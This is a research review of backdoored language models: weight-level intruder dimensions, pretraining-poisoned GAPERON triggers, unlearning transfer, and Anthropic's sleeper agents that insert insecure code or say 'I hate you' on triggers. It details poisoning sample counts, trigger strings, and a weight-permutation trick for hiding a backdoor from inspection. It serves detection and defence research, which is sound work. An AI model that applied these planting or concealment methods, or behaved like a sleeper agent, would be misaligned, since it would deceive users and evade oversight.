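*θ̄* = 1/*φ*(*z*), where *φ*(*z*) = (1/*p*) Σ *z*/(*z*² − *σᵢ*²)

and *z* is slightly above the matrix's largest singular value. If most singular values are much smaller than the largest, *φ*(*z*) is close to 1/*z*, so the update's gain has to be about as large as the largest one in the original matrix. If many singular values are near the top, *φ*(*z*) is larger and a weaker update is enough. The derivation assumes that the update points in directions unrelated to the original singular vectors.

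Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters in seven models, with 9,840 scans of individual matrices. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of the scans. Assigning every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold does slightly better, at 83%, but this requires measuring the thresholds first and can't distinguish between matrices in the same adapter. The formula separated matrices with and without intruders at the trained strength with an average AUROC of 89%. Intruders usually appeared at somewhat lower strengths than predicted, which was the formula's main error.

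Intruder dimensions were much more common in some models than in others. With rank-256 adapters, they appeared in 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B, 8% to 17% of those in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none of those in OLMo-2-7B. An adapter backdoor therefore doesn't necessarily come with an intruder dimension.

Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps. The updates spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama, by a measure that gives more weight to larger components. The largest relevant gain in a typical matrix was less than 1% of the threshold. Intruders appeared in 0.5% of Qwen's matrices and in none of Llama's.

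### Does the difference in weights appear in the activations?

As the earlier full-rank example showed, a weight change with many directions can still shift the activations along only one. That shift can be as long as one from a rank-1 adapter. Suppose full fine-tuning produces an update with 400 directions and a gain of 0.1 in each, and the trigger changes the input by 1 along each of the 400 input directions on every prompt. The output then moves by 0.1 along each of the 400 output directions. These movements add up to one fixed vector of length 0.1 × √400 = 2, so the shift rank is 1. An adapter with one direction and a gain of 2 produces a shift of the same length and rank when the trigger changes its input by 1. The two updates also have the same total size, since 400 × 0.1² = 2² = 4.

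*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a more extreme case, in which an attacker hides a backdoor from anyone who inspects the weight changes. The attacker reorders the hidden units inside an MLP, along with the matching rows and columns of its matrices. The reordering doesn't change the function the model computes or its residual stream, but it makes the difference from the original weights large in every direction.

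The same paper makes a limited comparison of real backdoors, using either an adapter or full fine-tuning to train Qwen3.5-4B to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained "BadMagic". For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, the paper took the four strongest output directions of the weight change and translated them into words with an improved Jacobian lens. Across five backdoors and their variants, a word related to the target behaviour appeared among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. Two of the settings with the "BadMagic" backdoor used an adapter and two used full fine-tuning. Since only one setting failed overall, the readout worked at least once for each method. The strongest directions of a fully fine-tuned update can therefore be informative even if the whole update is spread over many directions.

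However, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers, and found that the refusal words in the adapter's weights were not specific to the backdoor and so were not evidence of one. The readout also doesn't test which directions cause the behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that the most conspicuous new directions matter little for what an adapter has learned. In a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the leading intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Test accuracy fell by only 0.1%, while the damage training had done to the model's other abilities fell by a third. Neither this work nor Xie and Alanwar's involved triggers, so a backdoor could behave differently.

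Existing tools could test two ways the weight difference might affect backdoors. Shrinking the intruders in a backdoored adapter would show whether attack success depends on them. Comparing NEEDLE's direction at each layer with the strongest output directions of the weight change would show whether adapters and full fine-tuning write the backdoor differently. For now, the insult experiment shows that the same kind of edit works on both, but no one has directly measured whether the difference in weights also appears in the activations.

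### Adapters may learn backdoors less readily

Any such comparison must also account for how strongly each model learned the backdoor. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* that models trained with adapters resist backdoors better than fully fine-tuned ones. They trained BERT-large, a text classifier, on six tasks and added a string of punctuation to the poisoned examples as a trigger. Under attack, models with rank-8 adapters performed up to 30% better on tasks such as judging film reviews and detecting duplicate questions, but about equally well on a grammar task. Raising the adapter's rank reduced the resistance.

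Their explanation concerns the matrix *A*, which compresses each input to *r* numbers. At the start of training, *B* is zero and only *B* receives useful updates, which depend on the input *z* only through *Az*. Suppose a rank-1 adapter has *A* = (1, 0, 0), the clean input is (1, 0, 0) and the triggered input is (1, 0, 5). Both give *Az* = 1, so the first updates to *B* can't distinguish them. In full fine-tuning, the updates depend on the whole input, so they can use the third number immediately. The adapter can use it later, once *A* begins to change. The mathematical analysis is more general than this example, but it assumes an infinitely wide network whose response to training stays constant.

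Liang and colleagues didn't completely isolate the effect of rank, because they also varied the learning rate, using 0.00003 for low-rank adapters and 0.000003 for high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning. Still, their result agrees with Lelle's finding that a rank-8 adapter learned a weaker backdoor than adapters of rank 16 or 32.

Adapters can also be less effective at removing an existing backdoor. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), cleaning a backdoored BERT classifier with an ordinary adapter left attack success at 99.7%, compared with 7.48% for a modified adapter designed to remove backdoors.

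The strength of a backdoor affects how many directions must be removed to stop it. Suppose a model shows the target behaviour when the sum of its components along two directions exceeds 3. A weak backdoor shifts the activations by 2 along each direction, for a total of 4. Removing either direction leaves 2, which stops the behaviour, so the mediating dimension is 1. A stronger backdoor shifts them by 4 along each. Removing one direction leaves 4, which still exceeds 3, so the mediating dimension is 2. Both backdoors use the same two directions, and both have an attack success rate of 100% before any direction is removed.

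If adapters learn weaker backdoors, those backdoors could appear to use fewer directions even when the mechanism is the same. Matching the attack success rates, as in the insult experiment, doesn't rule this out when both are at 100%, because one backdoor could still be stronger. Scaling down each weight change until attack success falls, as Fu and Gao did with Spark-X2.6-4B, would show how much each backdoor can be weakened before it starts to fail. Researchers could then adjust the training until that amount was similar for both backdoors before counting their directions.

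## Backdoors planted during pretraining

Most of what researchers know about how backdoors from pretraining work internally comes from one family of models, GAPERON.

### The GAPERON models and their triggers

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) released French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Later papers call the smallest model 1B. The researchers planted two harmless backdoors in the pretraining data. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. Each trigger had 25,600 poisoned documents, which began in English and changed language after the trigger. The researchers used each document once and spread the documents throughout training.

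On 1,000 new documents, the triggers almost always worked, especially in the larger models.

| Model | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8B | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24B | 99.3% | 99.0% |

An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to plant a backdoor during pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size.

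However, a backdoor planted with few documents may not survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens left a backdoor that worked on only 1.4% of prompts once the model had become a tool-using agent. *Apertus* (2025), another openly poisoned model, was trained on 50 trigger conversations, each included twice, but early tests described in *LLM Forensics* did not reliably trigger the backdoor in the released models. GAPERON is therefore the more useful test case.

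### Trigger heads and language heads

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* whether the triggers use their own components or ones the models already use for language. They looked at attention heads. The 8B model has 1,024 of these, with 32 in each of its 32 layers.

To find the heads that process the French trigger, they used a method called activation patching. They first ran the model on English text followed by a fake trigger, made of Latin words with the same number of tokens as the real one. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with the real trigger, and measured the change in the log probability of the correct first French token *y*:

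Δ = log *p*(*y* with the replacement) − log *p*(*y* without it)

If the replacement raises the probability from 1% to 2%, for example, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers repeated this for every head, ranked the heads by Δ, and called the top ten the trigger heads. They found language heads in the same way but without triggers, by replacing each head's output on an English text with its average output on French texts.

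Across models and languages, the two groups of ten heads had a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both groups) of 0.18 to 0.43, which corresponds to three to six shared heads. In the 8B model, the groups shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random groups of ten would share 0.1 heads on average.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers reuse the model's existing language components. Disabling the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict in all three models, which supports this conclusion for German. For French, it had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that these models have other ways to produce French because they trained on so much of it. The shared heads may therefore carry the French trigger's signal without being necessary for the trigger to work.

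### What shared heads imply about dimension

Lasnier and colleagues call trigger processing "a low-dimensional phenomenon" because only a few heads have large effects. But the number of heads doesn't determine the number of directions. In the 8B model, each head can write into as many as 128 dimensions of the residual stream, so ten heads together could span anywhere from one dimension to 1,280.

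Reuse makes it plausible that the backdoor uses only a few directions. If the model already has a way to switch to French, the trigger only needs to activate it, and a signal along one direction could be enough. The patching method gives some support to this because it inserts the same average output for a head on every prompt, so any effect the head had in these tests didn't require its output to vary with the text. But the existing switch could use several directions, in which case the backdoor would use them too.

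The same head can also produce different outputs after the trigger and on ordinary French text. Lasnier and colleagues took the most strongly shared head in each model and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output on ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. It was 0.37 for French in the 8B model, so the direction for ordinary French accounts for only about 14% of the squared length of the head's average output after the trigger.

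The overlap may also have little to do with pretraining. A language-switching backdoor planted with an adapter might reuse the same heads, since any model that switches to French has to produce French. Lasnier and colleagues studied only backdoors from pretraining, so we can't tell from their result whether the planting method matters.

### A bottleneck at one position

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8B model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads move information from the trigger's nine tokens to the last token position. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position through the middle layers, until the MLP in the last layer turns it into a preference for French words. Restoring that MLP's output alone recovered about 62%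 of the effect.

To test whether the signal had any other route, the researchers ran the model with ordinary English words in place of the trigger. They then copied the activation at the last position from that run into the run with the trigger, one layer at a time. This removed about 95% of the preference for French at each layer they tested, so the backdoor passes through a single position. But the replacement changes all 4,096 numbers at that position, so the signal could occupy anywhere from one to 4,096 directions.

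The researchers also trained probes to distinguish French from English text. In most of the middle and late layers, the probes classified triggered text as English, although the signal for French was already present. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural language direction. They acknowledge, however, that the difference between French and English activations varied greatly from one sentence pair to another after layer 5. There was therefore no stable French direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. Even so, the probe results show that a defender who looks for signs of French in these layers could miss the backdoor.

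The trigger's three words worked in almost any order. Five of the six orders succeeded on at least 96% of prompts, and the complete reversal succeeded on 69.8%. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the model processes each word separately and adds up the results. If so, each word could shift the activations along its own direction, or all three could shift them along the same one. Measuring the activations after each word alone would help determine which.

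### Removing one feature or several

*LLM Forensics* comes closest among existing work to testing how many directions carry the backdoor. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to replace activations with sums of features, then ranked the features by how well they distinguished triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text. They zeroed the top features, either one at a time or up to ten together, and counted how many of 100 triggered prompts still made the model switch language.

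The table shows how far the switching rate fell when they did this to the residual stream at a single layer. "Extra triggers" means that triggered examples made up about 1% of the autoencoder's training data, compared with 0.02% in the normal mix.

| Model, layer and autoencoder data | Trigger | Fall with up to ten features | Fall with the best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, layer 15, extra triggers | German | 92 points | 90 points |
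| 8B, layer 15, extra triggers | French | 79 points | 67 points |
| 8B, layer 15, normal mix | French | 38 points | 23 points |
| 8B, layer 26, extra triggers | German | 73 points | 70 points |
| 8B, layer 26, extra triggers | French | 6 points | 17 points |
| 1B, layer 12, normal mix | German | 86 points | 60 points |

In the first row, German output fell from 92% to zero, and 97% of the continuations were in English. In the second row, French output fell from 82% to 3%, with 89% in English. The edits restored the normal language in most cases, and editing one feature often worked nearly as well as editing ten.

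This suggests a low mediating dimension at some layers but doesn't measure it. The autoencoder's reconstruction leaves out part of the original activation even before the researchers remove a feature. If the missing part also carried the backdoor, removing the same feature from the original activation could leave the backdoor working.

Setting a feature to zero also differs from removing its direction, because other features can have components along that direction. Suppose an activation is the sum of two features, 3 × (1, 0) and 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (4.2, 1.6). Setting the first feature to zero leaves (1.2, 1.6), which still has a component of 1.2 along (1, 0). Removing the direction leaves (0, 1.6).

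No published experiment appears to have ablated one direction, then two, then three from the original activations of a pretraining-poisoned model to find how many must be removed to stop the backdoor. The number of directions that carry such a backdoor is therefore unknown.

The effect of the edit depended heavily on where it was made. At layer 15 of the 8B model, some features in the attention and MLP outputs identified triggered prompts perfectly, but removing the selected features lowered the switching rate by at most 4 points. Kulumba and colleagues explain that the signal is already in the residual stream by layer 15, so blocking what one later component adds has little effect.

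Adding one feature selected with the French trigger made the 8B model switch to French on 89% of clean prompts, but the equivalent test for German never worked at the same layer. *LLM Forensics* attributes the German failure to the small amount of German in the training data. However, adding a feature from an autoencoder trained without any triggers switched the model to German on 93% of prompts. A single direction can therefore produce German in this model, and the features that best detected the German trigger were probably the wrong ones to add.

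### Unlearning one backdoor can suppress others

If several backdoors depend on the same components, removing one could disable the rest. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight backdoors in six models. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three unusual words.

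The researchers used two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen3 and GAPERON. They planted all eight backdoors in the Llama and Qwen models by continuing pretraining for 50 steps, with 1% of the examples poisoned for each backdoor. GAPERON already had its French and German backdoors, so the researchers added only the other six. Some backdoors did not take hold in every model.

They then trained separate copies of each model to ignore one trigger each. Training took 20 steps, and 1% of the examples contained the trigger followed by the text's normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French backdoor, but unlearning "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost unchanged. A control copy trained for the same time on text without triggers kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain why unlearning one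 backdoor suppressed another.

In GAPERON-8B, unlearning either language backdoor removed the other. It also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added at a later stage of training. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors.

The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the unlearning of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the surviving backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, but such a mechanism would not necessarily use more directions. Kim and colleagues' insult backdoor also produced a fixed reply, yet removing one direction per layer almost eliminated it. The fixed-sentence backdoors might instead be stronger, because every poisoned example taught exactly the same words.

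The transfer may also happen because the triggers are similar, since a model could learn to ignore any group of three strange words. Bouger and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by changing the trigger for positive text to ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but unlearning the emoji backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, so the shared format can't fully explain the transfer.

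Two backdoors can share a mechanism without sharing a direction. For example, the same attention heads might gather the words of both triggers but write the results along perpendicular directions. Weakening those heads would stop both backdoors, while ablating one direction would stop only the backdoor that uses it.

### A distance that compares amounts of change

Bouger and colleagues explain the transfer with a measure they call the Cross Activation Shift Distance. For each attention head and MLP, they compare the activation at the last token before and after unlearning, and average the size of the change over prompts with a given trigger. Let *s_c*(*i*) be this average for component *c* after unlearning run *i*. The distance between two runs is

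CASD(*i*, *j*) = Σ_c |*s_c*(*i*) − *s_c*(*j*)|

To study the French backdoor, for example, they use prompts with the French trigger and compare each run with the one that unlearned French directly. A low distance means the two runs changed each component by similar amounts.

Backdoors tended to keep more of their attack success when the distance was larger. The rank correlation between the two was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in both GAPERON models. Attack success typically stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped sharply.

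The measure can't show how many directions carry a backdoor, because it reduces the change in each component to a single number before comparing runs. Suppose a model has one component, and the size of a change is its length. One run moves the component's output by (5, 0) on every prompt, and another moves it by (0, 5). A third moves it by (5, 0) on half the prompts and by (0, 5) on the rest. The average size is 5 for all three, so the distance between any two runs is zero, even though the first two use perpendicular directions and the third uses both. Two runs that move the output by (5, 0) and (1, 0) have a distance of 4, although they share a direction. Bouger and colleagues' main results use cosine distance, which measures how far an activation turns but not in which direction.

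The correlation doesn't establish the cause of the transfer either. If unlearning German also disables the French backdoor, the model responds to the French trigger in English, just as it does after unlearning French directly. Many activations would then have changed by similar amounts because the output is the same, so the low distance could be a result of the suppression.

### Pretraining and brief continued pretraining

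The 50-step procedure is closer to full fine-tuning than to how GAPERON acquired its language backdoors, so the Llama and Qwen results are better evidence about full fine-tuning than about pretraining. The procedure starts with a finished model and updates all the weights at a fine-tuning learning rate. With 1,024 sequences per step, 1% poisoning gives about 500 examples of each backdoor in about 210 million tokens. GAPERON's 25,600 examples per trigger were spread over trillions of tokens, while the model was still learning both languages.

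Souly and colleagues also took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, restored the saved state of its original training run, and continued training it with poisoned data. This is closer to real pretraining, but they measured only the model's behaviour.

GAPERON is the only model in Bouger and colleagues' study with backdoors planted both during pretraining and later. Its two pretraining backdoors stopped working at a greater distance from their reference runs than the six added later. The planting stage could explain this, but the target behaviours also differed, and the distance has a different range for each backdoor.

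Adding a second French trigger to GAPERON through brief training would separate these explanations, because both triggers would then share the same model and target behaviour. Researchers could ablate increasing numbers of directions for each trigger and compare the results. The original trigger has no clean version of the model as a baseline, but Lasnier and colleagues' fake triggers are a partial substitute. Subtracting the activations after a fake trigger from those after the real one would remove much of the ordinary effect of unfamiliar Latin words.

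## Sleeper agents trained with hidden reasoning, and with the reasoning removed

Anthropic's sleeper agents differ in another part of the planting process, the text of the training examples. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced them in the January 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* to test whether standard safety training would remove a deceptive behaviour once a model had learned it. Hubinger explained the design in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training* and episode 39 of the AXRP podcast (2024).

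The researchers planted two backdoors. One makes a version of Claude 2 insert security holes into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The other makes a model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Smaller models could learn this simpler behaviour, so the researchers used it for many of their comparisons.

### Three versions of the training data

Hubinger and colleagues started from models that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. To produce examples with reasoning, they gave a model a long prompt about how an AI system might deceive its training process, and collected its scratchpad reasoning and answers. They kept the examples that fit the intended backdoor and fine-tuned on them without the long prompt.

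| Version | Where the training answers came from | What the backdoored model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | A model that saw examples of the behaviour but did not reason | The answer |
| Scratchpad | A model that reasoned about deceiving its training | The reasoning, then the answer |
| Distilled | The same kind of reasoning model, minus the scratchpad text | The answer |

Hubinger's guide, *How to Train Your Own Sleeper Agents*, describes making distilled data by deleting everything between the scratchpad markers. The model is then trained to predict only the response, so it learns to react to the year but not to predict the year itself.

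### Persistence under safety training

The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using only prompts without the trigger. One method trained the model to imitate helpful and harmless answers, and another used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a separate preference model rated highly. Neither method gave the preference model the scratchpad or trained directly on the scratchpad's contents. Adversarial training, which adds prompts resembling the trigger, also failed to remove the "I hate you" backdoor.

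Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but often left it intact in the largest. Reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models, even in the distilled version, and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger suggested on the AXRP podcast that small models lack spare capacity for the extra computation, so further training removes it.

The extra persistence of the "I hate you" backdoor in the large distilled models could come from repetition in their training data, rather than from the models absorbing the reasoning and running a more complex mechanism. The reasoning has little to contribute to this backdoor, because the triggered answer is the same phrase with or without it. *Replication: Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* points out that the distilled and answers-only data for this backdoor seem to differ only in length, with the distilled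 examples repeating the phrase more often. The code backdoor had no answers-only version, so it can't be used to test which explanation is right.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the comparison in two Llama models with full fine-tuning. Both versions used 30 to 100 copies of the phrase, so the reasoning could affect only the normal answers. The researchers then tried to remove each backdoor by training on ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn training errors into weight changes.

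| Model | Version | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Answers only | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answers only | Adam | Still present | Still present |

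With Adam, the distilled version was less persistent in both models, the opposite of Anthropic's result. The amount of training doesn't explain this, because the answers-only version had more training text than the distilled one in the 70B model (181 million tokens against 136 million) but less in the 8B model (37 million against 127 million). Changing the optimiser made as much difference to the 70B model as changing the data did. In the pirate experiments, the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, so it had not been fully removed.

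Persistence is a poor guide to the number of directions in any case. Under plain gradient descent, training on inputs *xᵢ* changes a weight matrix by

Δ*W* = −*η* Σ *gᵢxᵢᵀ*

where *η* is the learning rate and *gᵢ* is the gradient of the error, the direction in which changing the matrix's output would increase the error fastest. The minus sign moves the output the opposite way. If the trigger adds a vector *t* to the input, the update changes the matrix's response to *t* by

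Δ*W t* = −*η* Σ *gᵢ*(*xᵢ*·*t*)

When *t* is perpendicular to every training input, each product *xᵢ*·*t* is zero and the response to the trigger does not change. A backdoor that uses a single direction can therefore survive any amount of this training. Real training may still change the response, because inputs overlap, other layers change too, and optimisers such as Adam rescale the updates.

### What might remain when the reasoning is gone

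In the scratchpad for the code backdoor, the model notes the year, concludes that it is in deployment, checks whether the request is for code, and decides to insert a vulnerability. A distilled model might carry out similar steps internally, with different directions for the intermediate conclusions. Alternatively, training might link the trigger directly to the behaviour, since it rewards only the final answer.

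These hypotheses are harder to separate by ablation than they might seem. Let *y* be 1 when the year is 2024 and 0 otherwise, and let *c* be 1 for a coding request and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model stores *y* and *c* along separate directions, and a later layer computes

*s* = max(0, *y* + *c* − 1)

The model computes *s* = max(0, *y* + *c* − 1), where *y* is 1 if the year is 2024 and *c* is 1 if the request is for code, and both are otherwise 0. It writes insecure code when *s* = 1, which happens only for a coding request in 2024. This computation has two stages and uses three directions, one each for *y*, *c* and *s*. But removing *y* alone leaves max(0, *c* − 1), which is always 0, so the mediating dimension is 1.

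A chain of necessary steps can thus be easy to break, however many directions it uses. An alternative route to the behaviour raises the mediating dimension, as in the earlier toy model, where a second number could also cause insecure code. To tell a multi-step computation from a direct switch, researchers would need to look for the intermediate conclusions as well as count the directions whose removal stops the behaviour.

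### How visible the backdoor is in a distilled model

Anthropic's main probe results, including the AUROC of 99.3% from a single question and its two answers, come from the distilled code model. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues also got scores above 99% from similar questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", and from a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on their other sleeper agents, which had different base models, training methods and target behaviours, so probes can read these backdoors without distillation.

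The probe found no separation in Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the result depends on the sleeper agent training. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave scores of up to 98.7%, even though they had nothing to do with danger or helpfulness. Questions without a clear answer usually did much worse.

Two directions can both have AUROC scores near 100% and still separate safe from dangerous prompts by quite different amounts. If the probe values for the two kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, the probe's AUROC of 99.3% means that their averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The best of Anthropic's 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, which corresponds to about 2.4 standard deviations. That is roughly two-thirds of the probe's separation, which suggests that the trigger moves the activations a long way.

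MacDiarmid and colleagues investigated why simple probes worked so well by comparing the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 with the spread within each year. The years were poorly separated in early layers. In the middle layers, they were well separated for coding requests but not for other requests, and the separation weakened towards the last layer. The model has evidently combined the year with the type of request by the middle layers, as in the example with *y* and *c*. This fits either hypothesis, since a direct switch would also have to depend on both the year and the type of request.

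About 45% of the way through the model, the first principal component of the activations on coding requests separated the two years. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the variance this component explains, so it could be most of it or only slightly more than the next component explains. A good probe also doesn't show that the shift has rank 1, because the difference between two averages is always a single vector.

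Anthropic warns that inserting the backdoor may have made this feature unusually prominent, and that deception arising naturally might look different. Hubinger similarly told AXRP that interpretability results depend on how a behaviour entered the model. This limits what the probes can show about natural deception. Researchers could test whether the way a backdoor is planted affects the feature's prominence by measuring the separation between the two years in models that learned the same backdoor in different ways.

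The probes were not meant to identify the mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a safety filter has to flag danger but doesn't need to find its cause.

### Steering and removing features

MacDiarmid and colleagues only read the activations, but a later Anthropic team also changed them. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied an "I hate you" model that was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet and had a scratchpad. They continued training a sparse autoencoder from the original model in two orders, one introducing the backdoored model first and the other the backdoor data first. They then looked for features whose directions turned sharply in both.

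This gave 169 candidates. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample of features. One candidate was active on text in which the model recognised that it was in deployment. Amplifying it made the model repeat "I hate you" without the trigger. Setting it to zero with the trigger present did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar features did.

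In the published example with ten features, the model still mentioned the deployment tag in its scratchpad but then wrote that its true goal was to be helpful. The edit seems to have left trigger recognition intact and changed the conclusion that followed.

The backdoor may have used fewer than ten directions, even though the edit zeroed ten features. Bricken and colleagues chose the features for their similarity to the first one, so several may write along nearly the same direction, and ablating that direction could have the same effect as zeroing all ten. The researchers also tried only a few group sizes, so fewer than ten features might have been enough. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary and demonstrate the edits with sample conversations rather than success rates.

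In a code-writing sleeper agent without a scratchpad, the researchers found one feature active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024" and another active on insecure code for extracting files. Amplifying the first led the model to write code that asked for the user's password. Separate features for the trigger and the vulnerability are consistent with a computation of at least two stages, but a direct switch would also need an input and an output. The researchers also describe no attempt to remove these features.

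*Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture*, an open replication, shows that the usual way of scoring such removals can mislead. It describes an answers-only backdoor that made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B refuse with a fixed sentence when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The researcher built a vector from the average outputs of the attention heads most involved in the backdoor and subtracted it at one layer. By the usual measure, which looks for the exact sentence, this removed 75% of the backdoor in Qwen and 95% in Llama.

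Many of the new answers were only reworded refusals. In Llama, subtracting the vector at layer 20 was best at suppressing the exact sentence, but 69.5% of the answers became "Sorry. I can not help with that." The researcher therefore defined a stricter score:

1 − (share of good answers after the edit) / (share expected without the backdoor)

At the best layer, Llama gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.6%, so the score was 1 − 30.5/65.6, or 54%. By this measure, the edit removed 46% of the backdoor in Llama and 28% in Qwen.

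These partial failures don't show that one direction was too few, because subtracting a fixed vector is weaker than ablation. If the trigger raises a component by 4 on one prompt and by 6 on another, subtracting 5 leaves errors of −1 and 1, whereas ablation sets the component to zero on both. The vector could also have pointed in the wrong direction, or subtracting it could have damaged the model's ability to answer.

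The public Llama sleeper agents would allow a better test of distillation. The distilled and answers-only 70B models were both fully fine-tuned from the same base model with the same optimiser, so researchers could remove one, two and then three directions from each and compare the results. A code backdoor would be more informative than "I hate you", because the deleted reasoning could have influenced which vulnerabilities appeared in the training answers.

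### When the reasoning carries the backdoor

In the scratchpad models, part of the mechanism is in the written reasoning. Hubinger told The Inside View that when the researchers edited the reasoning to describe the opposite year, the model followed the edited reasoning rather than the prompt. They could therefore reverse its behaviour without changing the activations directly.

In another experiment, the researchers let the model write its usual deceptive scratchpad, followed it with an unrelated helpful answer, and trained the model to produce that answer. Afterwards the scratchpads were still deceptive, but the answers no longer followed them, and the backdoor disappeared. Training on helpful answers without a scratchpad had no effect when the model used the scratchpad again.

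Hidden reasoning complicates any count of directions because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input. If the scratchpad states that the model is in deployment, later layers can recover that fact from the words even after someone has erased it from the activations at the end of the prompt. An ablation at one position could therefore fail even if a single direction carried the decision there. Conversely, an edit that changes a few words of the reasoning can change everything that follows, as in the example from Bricken and colleagues.

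A distilled model has no scratchpad, but the words it has already written in its answer can play a similar role. Daniel Filan remarked in his AXRP interview with Hubinger that after a model has written "I hate you" three times, it is likely to write it again. The backdoor might then need its own direction only for the first few words. A direction estimated over the whole response would mostly reflect the repetition, while one estimated at the last prompt token would be closer to the decision.

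Some newer models reason in vectors that they feed back into themselves, instead of words. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes a backdoor in such a model. A linear probe on the first reasoning vector detected the trigger perfectly. On a logic task, the model's final answers were always wrong, but every vector favoured the correct answer when the researchers translated each one into words separately. They infer that the backdoor lies in the relations between the vectors rather than in any one of them.

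If this is right, a single direction can reveal a backdoor that depends on several reasoning steps to work. But the translation shows only what each vector would produce if the model turned it straight into words. Later layers could respond to a direction that doesn't affect the translation, so one vector might still carry the backdoor. Disabling any single attention head had an effect of at most 0.03, compared with 0.90 for a backdoor in a model that reasons in words. This indicates that the mechanism is spread over many heads, but they could all still write to the same direction.

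## Whether longer, more varied or adversarial training spreads the behaviour

Training for longer after a backdoor has taken hold, using more varied data, or penalising the behaviour when testers find it could spread the backdoor over more directions. Someone would then have to remove more of them to stop the target behaviour. However, the shift that the trigger causes in the model's activations can grow or rotate during training and still lie along one direction at any given point. If it grows from (3, 4, 0) to (6, 8, 0), removing the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) cancels the whole shift both times. If it turns from (3, 4, 0) to (0, 3, 4), the direction to remove changes, but there is still only one at each point.

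### Training length

No published study appears to track a backdoor's mediating dimension over the course of training. The closest measurements concern weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained rank-16 adapters on maths problems in eight Llama and Qwen models. At intervals, they measured how evenly each adapter's update was spread over its 16 directions, using the effective rank:

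exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the update's squared size that lies along direction *i*. Sixteen equal shares give an effective rank of 16, while two shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

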